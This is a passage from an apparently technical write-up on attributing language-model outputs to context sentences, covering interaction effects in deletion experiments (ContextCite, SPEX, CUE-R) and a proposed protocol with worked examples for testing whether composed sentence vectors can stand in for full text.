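The last term is there because f(A) and f(B) both include the starting value, just as two separate estimates both include the prior. Suppose the logit is −2 with neither sentence and −1 with either one. Additivity predicts −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 with both, a probability of 50 percent. If the actual logit is 3, a probability of 95 percent, the interaction is

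3 − (−1) − (−1) + (−2) = 3,

where additivity predicts 0. This could happen if A names a film's director and B says where that director was born.

Interactions can also be negative. If A and B state the same fact, the logit might be −2 with neither, 1 with either and 1 with both, which gives an interaction of −3. Deleting only A or only B leaves the logit at 1, so a method that deletes one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite's additive formula to fail in such cases, and recommend checking it on a few deletions left out of the fit. They also note that deleting a sentence can change what another one means. If a context says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

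The LDS can miss even a large interaction. For logits of −2, −1, −1 and 3, the best additive fit predicts −2.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 2.25. These predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is 1, but each is off by 0.75 and the fit leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained. An LDS near 1 is therefore good evidence that adding effects ranks contexts correctly, but little evidence of whether sentences interact.

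*CUE-R* (2026) reports how deleting supporting passages changed Qwen3-8B's F1 score on 51 HotpotQA questions. Deleting one passage lowered the score by 0.205, deleting the other lowered it by 0.186, and deleting both lowered it by 0.493. If the effects were additive, deleting both would have lowered it by 0.391. The interaction is 0.391 − 0.493, or about −0.10, so on average the passages partly substituted for each other, which is surprising for questions that are supposed to require both.

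In 7 of the 51 questions, the answer survived deleting either passage alone but not both. *CUE-R* calls these passages complementary, but two copies of the same fact would produce the same pattern. The average may also hide positive interactions in other questions, where deleting either passage was enough to ruin the answer. In 10 questions, deleting both passages did more harm than the worse single deletion. *CUE-R* treats this as a sign of non-additivity, but additive effects would often produce the same result.

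The effects of deleting sentences seem to add up well within a paragraph. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) compared the effect of deleting a whole paragraph from a HotpotQA context with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one at a time. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.97. But most paragraphs in HotpotQA are irrelevant, and the facts a model has to combine are usually in different paragraphs, so the comparison leaves out the interactions one would most expect. The correlation also doesn't show that the two are equal, since it would be just as high if every paragraph's effect were twice the sum.

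People who build search systems have run into the same problem. Jain and Garimella (2025) argue in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* that a passage's usefulness depends on which other passages the model has, and they train a small model to account for this. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) trains a scorer on complete sets of passages, because some passages are relevant only through their connection to others.

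### Methods that find interactions

A context of 128 sentences contains 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three, so checking each one is impractical. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) assumes that only a few groups matter. It chooses the deletions with a technique from error-correcting codes, so that the responsible groups can be identified from the combined results. In one HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, the most important three-sentence interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Across three datasets, the method predicted the effects of new deletions up to about 20 percent better than additive scores did. It can fail if many groups matter at once.

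Additive scores can mislead when words interact. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. SPEX identifies them as a pair, which is more accurate because the two negatives cancel.

SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model for 100 sentences or words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the tendency that when a large group matters, its subgroups usually matter too. They fit decision trees to the results of random deletions and extracted the interactions from the trees. They tested this on HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, among other inputs. As they added more deletions to the data, the additive fit stopped improving while the trees kept getting better, so a shortage of data can't explain the additive method's errors.

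However, some of those errors may come from the scale of measurement. For HotpotQA, Butler and colleagues describe their measure as perplexity, whereas ContextCite uses logits. Suppose the perplexity of the answer is 8 with neither of two sentences, 4 with either one alone and 2 with both. Each sentence halves the perplexity, so the effects on its logarithm add exactly, but the original scale shows an interaction of 2 − 4 − 4 + 8 = 2. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore check whether it remains on a logarithmic scale.

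### A proposed protocol: fit on some combinations, test on others

Deletion experiments never give the model a composed vector, and many substitution experiments use an encoder that has processed the surrounding text. The protocol proposed below is meant to test composition more directly. It combines checks that researchers have mostly run separately.

The first test is whether a rule predicts vectors for texts it wasn't fitted to. Researchers would encode each sentence alone, because sentence vectors made by averaging hidden states from the joined text would combine into that text's average by arithmetic alone. They would then fit a rule, such as a weighted sum or a small network, that predicts the joined text's vector from the sentence vectors. The test should include new pairings of sentences from the fitting data, pairs of entirely new sentences, and texts with more sentences than any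 used for fitting.

Testing larger groups matters because a rule can work for pairs but fail when applied repeatedly. Suppose the best rule for two sentences is a plain average. If a program averages the vectors for sentences A and B, then averages the result with C, and then averages that result with D, the weights of the four sentences are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so D counts four times as much as A.

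A test of composition should subtract the average vector of all texts, then check whether the rule predicts the whole text's vector better than the best single sentence's vector does. This catches rules that look accurate only because all vectors are similar or because one part dominates the whole. Failing to beat the single sentence on new combinations counts against a rule.

### Replace text at three levels

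Next, researchers would represent each sentence, section and document with two vectors. They would get the direct vector by having the model read the whole unit at once and pooling its hidden states. They would get the composed vector by applying the composition rule to parts that the model has read separately. The parts are phrases for a sentence, sentences for a section, and sections for a document.

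Comparing the two separates the error caused by pooling from the error caused by composing. The table shows invented results, measured as the KL divergence from the model's predictions with the full text.

| Unit | Direct vector | Composed vector | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.05 | 0.06 | The rule works |
| Section | 0.10 | 0.60 | The rule fails |
| Document | 1.40 | 1.45 | No verdict on the rule |

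In the last row, the direct vector is so poor that the test can't show whether composition works. A single vector might be too small to represent a document, or the model might be unable to use that kind of pooled vector.

Documents are usually longer than sentences, so their vectors compress more tokens. Including some very short documents and very long sentences would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the type of unit. If composition works much worse for a 60-token document than for a 60-token sentence, the difference isn't due to length.

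### Measure many continuations and let the model write

For each text, researchers would prepare perhaps a hundred prompts that ask about its main point, small details, and facts that have to be combined, along with some that simply continue the text. The model would write a response y to each prompt q from the full text. The error is then the average, over all prompts and all tokens of the responses, of

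KL( p(next | text, q, y so far) ‖ p(next | vectors, q, y so far) ).

The test needs many prompts because a vector may preserve the answer to one question and lose the answers to the rest. The average divergence can hide such a loss, so the report should also include the divergence on the worst tenth of prompts. For example, if the divergence is 0.01 for 99 prompts and 3 for the last, the average is only 0.04, yet the last prompt might be the only one whose answer is a date. If composed vectors fail on the worst tenth and direct vectors don't, that counts against composition even when the overall averages are close.

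Some prompts should also add new evidence and ask the model to reconsider, as the coin-toss experiments did. If the model first answers correctly from a composed vector but then changes its answer too easily, the vector has lost information about how much evidence there was.

The formula supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so researchers should also have the model write its own answers from the vectors and grade them. Crammed vectors often failed this test after scoring nearly perfectly on the formula. If composed vectors showed a similar drop and direct vectors did not, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

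### Comparisons that catch false successes

A low error means little without something to compare it with. Each of these comparisons guards against a different mistake:

| Comparison | Mistake it catches | Result that would count against composition |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, slightly reworded | Treating normal sensitivity to wording as a failure | Composed vectors change predictions far more than rewording does |
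| No context | Crediting the vectors with answers the model already knew | Composed vectors barely improve on no context |
| Another document on the same topic | Vectors that record only the topic | The wrong document's vectors work nearly as well |
| Random groups of the same sizes | Assuming that sentences make better units than arbitrary groups | Random groups work just as well |
| Shuffled sentences | A rule that ignores order | Shuffling changes predictions from the text but not from the vectors |
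| Swapped roles | A vector that only lists the words | The model gives the same answer for both versions |

The random groups must remove as many positions as the real sentences do. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the amount of compression rather than the grouping. If random groups work as well as real sentences, that would undermine the idea that sentences are natural units, but summing could still be a good way to combine whatever units one chooses.

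For shuffled sentences, it's possible to calculate how badly a plain sum must do. Take the sentences "The board set the price at 10 euros" and "The board set the price at 20 euros", and suppose a model reading the text gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever price comes last. The sum of the separately encoded sentences is identical in both orders, so the model must make the same prediction from it. The best compromise is 0.5 for each price, and the KL divergence is then

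0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49,

in either order. No amount of training can bring the average below this figure, because the sum contains nothing to tell the two texts apart. A rule that treats earlier and later segments differently, such as the decay rule for recurrent models, could do better.

To test whether composed vectors preserve who did what to whom, researchers could change one sentence in a section from "The bank sued the builder" to "The builder sued the bank" and ask the model who sued. Suppose the change moves the log-odds of "bank" against "builder" from 3 to −3 when the model has the full text, but only from 0.5 to −0.5 when it has the composed vectors. The composed vectors then retain a sixth of the effect. Counting right answers would miss this loss, because the model would still answer correctly for both versions of the sentence.

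The protocol should also include pairs of sentences whose interactions are known from deleting sentences. In the example with an interaction of 3, the logit should be close to 3 when the model receives the composed vector for both sentences. A logit near 0 would mean that the vector preserved the sentences' separate effects but not their interaction. Encoding documents separately tends to hurt most on multi-hop questions, so leaving out such pairs would make any composition rule look better than it is.

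Repeated sentences can test whether a composition rule counts the same information twice. *CUE-R* found that giving Qwen3-8B a second copy of a passage left its accuracy unchanged at 58.5 percent, whereas a sum would count the passage twice. The test should measure KL divergence as well as accuracy, because double counting may change only the model's confidence.

### Test frozen and trained readers separately

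Researchers should test the composed vectors first on an unmodified model, then on one trained to use them. They should report both results separately, because the first test shows whether a model can already use composed vectors and the second shows whether it can learn to. They should also give a copy of the model the same training with the full text instead of the vectors, to measure how much of the improvement comes from practice with the questions.

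The trained model should receive a single composed vector for the section, so that it can use only what the rule has preserved. If it instead receives a separate vector for every sentence, it can learn to combine them itself, and its success doesn't support the rule. With either input, the test should use sentence combinations that were absent from training, because the model might otherwise learn what particular combinations mean.

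If the unmodified model fails and the trained one succeeds, the composed vectors contain the information needed, but in a form the original model can't use. The clearest evidence against a composition rule would be a trained model that does well with direct vectors and badly with composed ones, after equal training with each. Even that would rule out only the rule tested, because a small network might succeed where a weighted sum fails.

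Fixing the standard for success in advance would stop researchers from adjusting it to fit the result. They could, for example, require composed vectors to keep 90 percent of the text's benefit, though the exact figure is arbitrary. This applies the idea behind the teacher-normalised score to KL divergence. If the divergence from the full-text predictions is 2.0 with no context, the composed vectors would have to reduce it to 0.2.

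### Which claim each test can support

In this table, "frozen" means that the model receiving the vectors is unmodified.

| Test | Claim that success would support | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences and add up their effects | Sentences have additive effects on one response | Do any vectors add up? |
| Fit interactions among sentences | The model's response depends on certain sentences jointly | How do its vectors represent this? |
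| Detect a property from a pooled vector | The vector contains information about that property | Does the model use this information? |
| Predict the vectors of new combinations | A whole's vector is predictable from its parts | Can a model use the predicted vector? |
| Direct vectors, frozen model | An unmodified model can use pooled vectors | Can separately read parts produce them? |
| Composed vectors, frozen model | An unmodified model can use vectors built from parts | Are they close to the model's own vectors? |
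| Direct vectors, trained model | Developers can train a model to use pooled vectors | Can separately read parts produce them? |
| Composed vectors, trained model | Developers can train a model to use vectors built from parts | Could the original model use them? |
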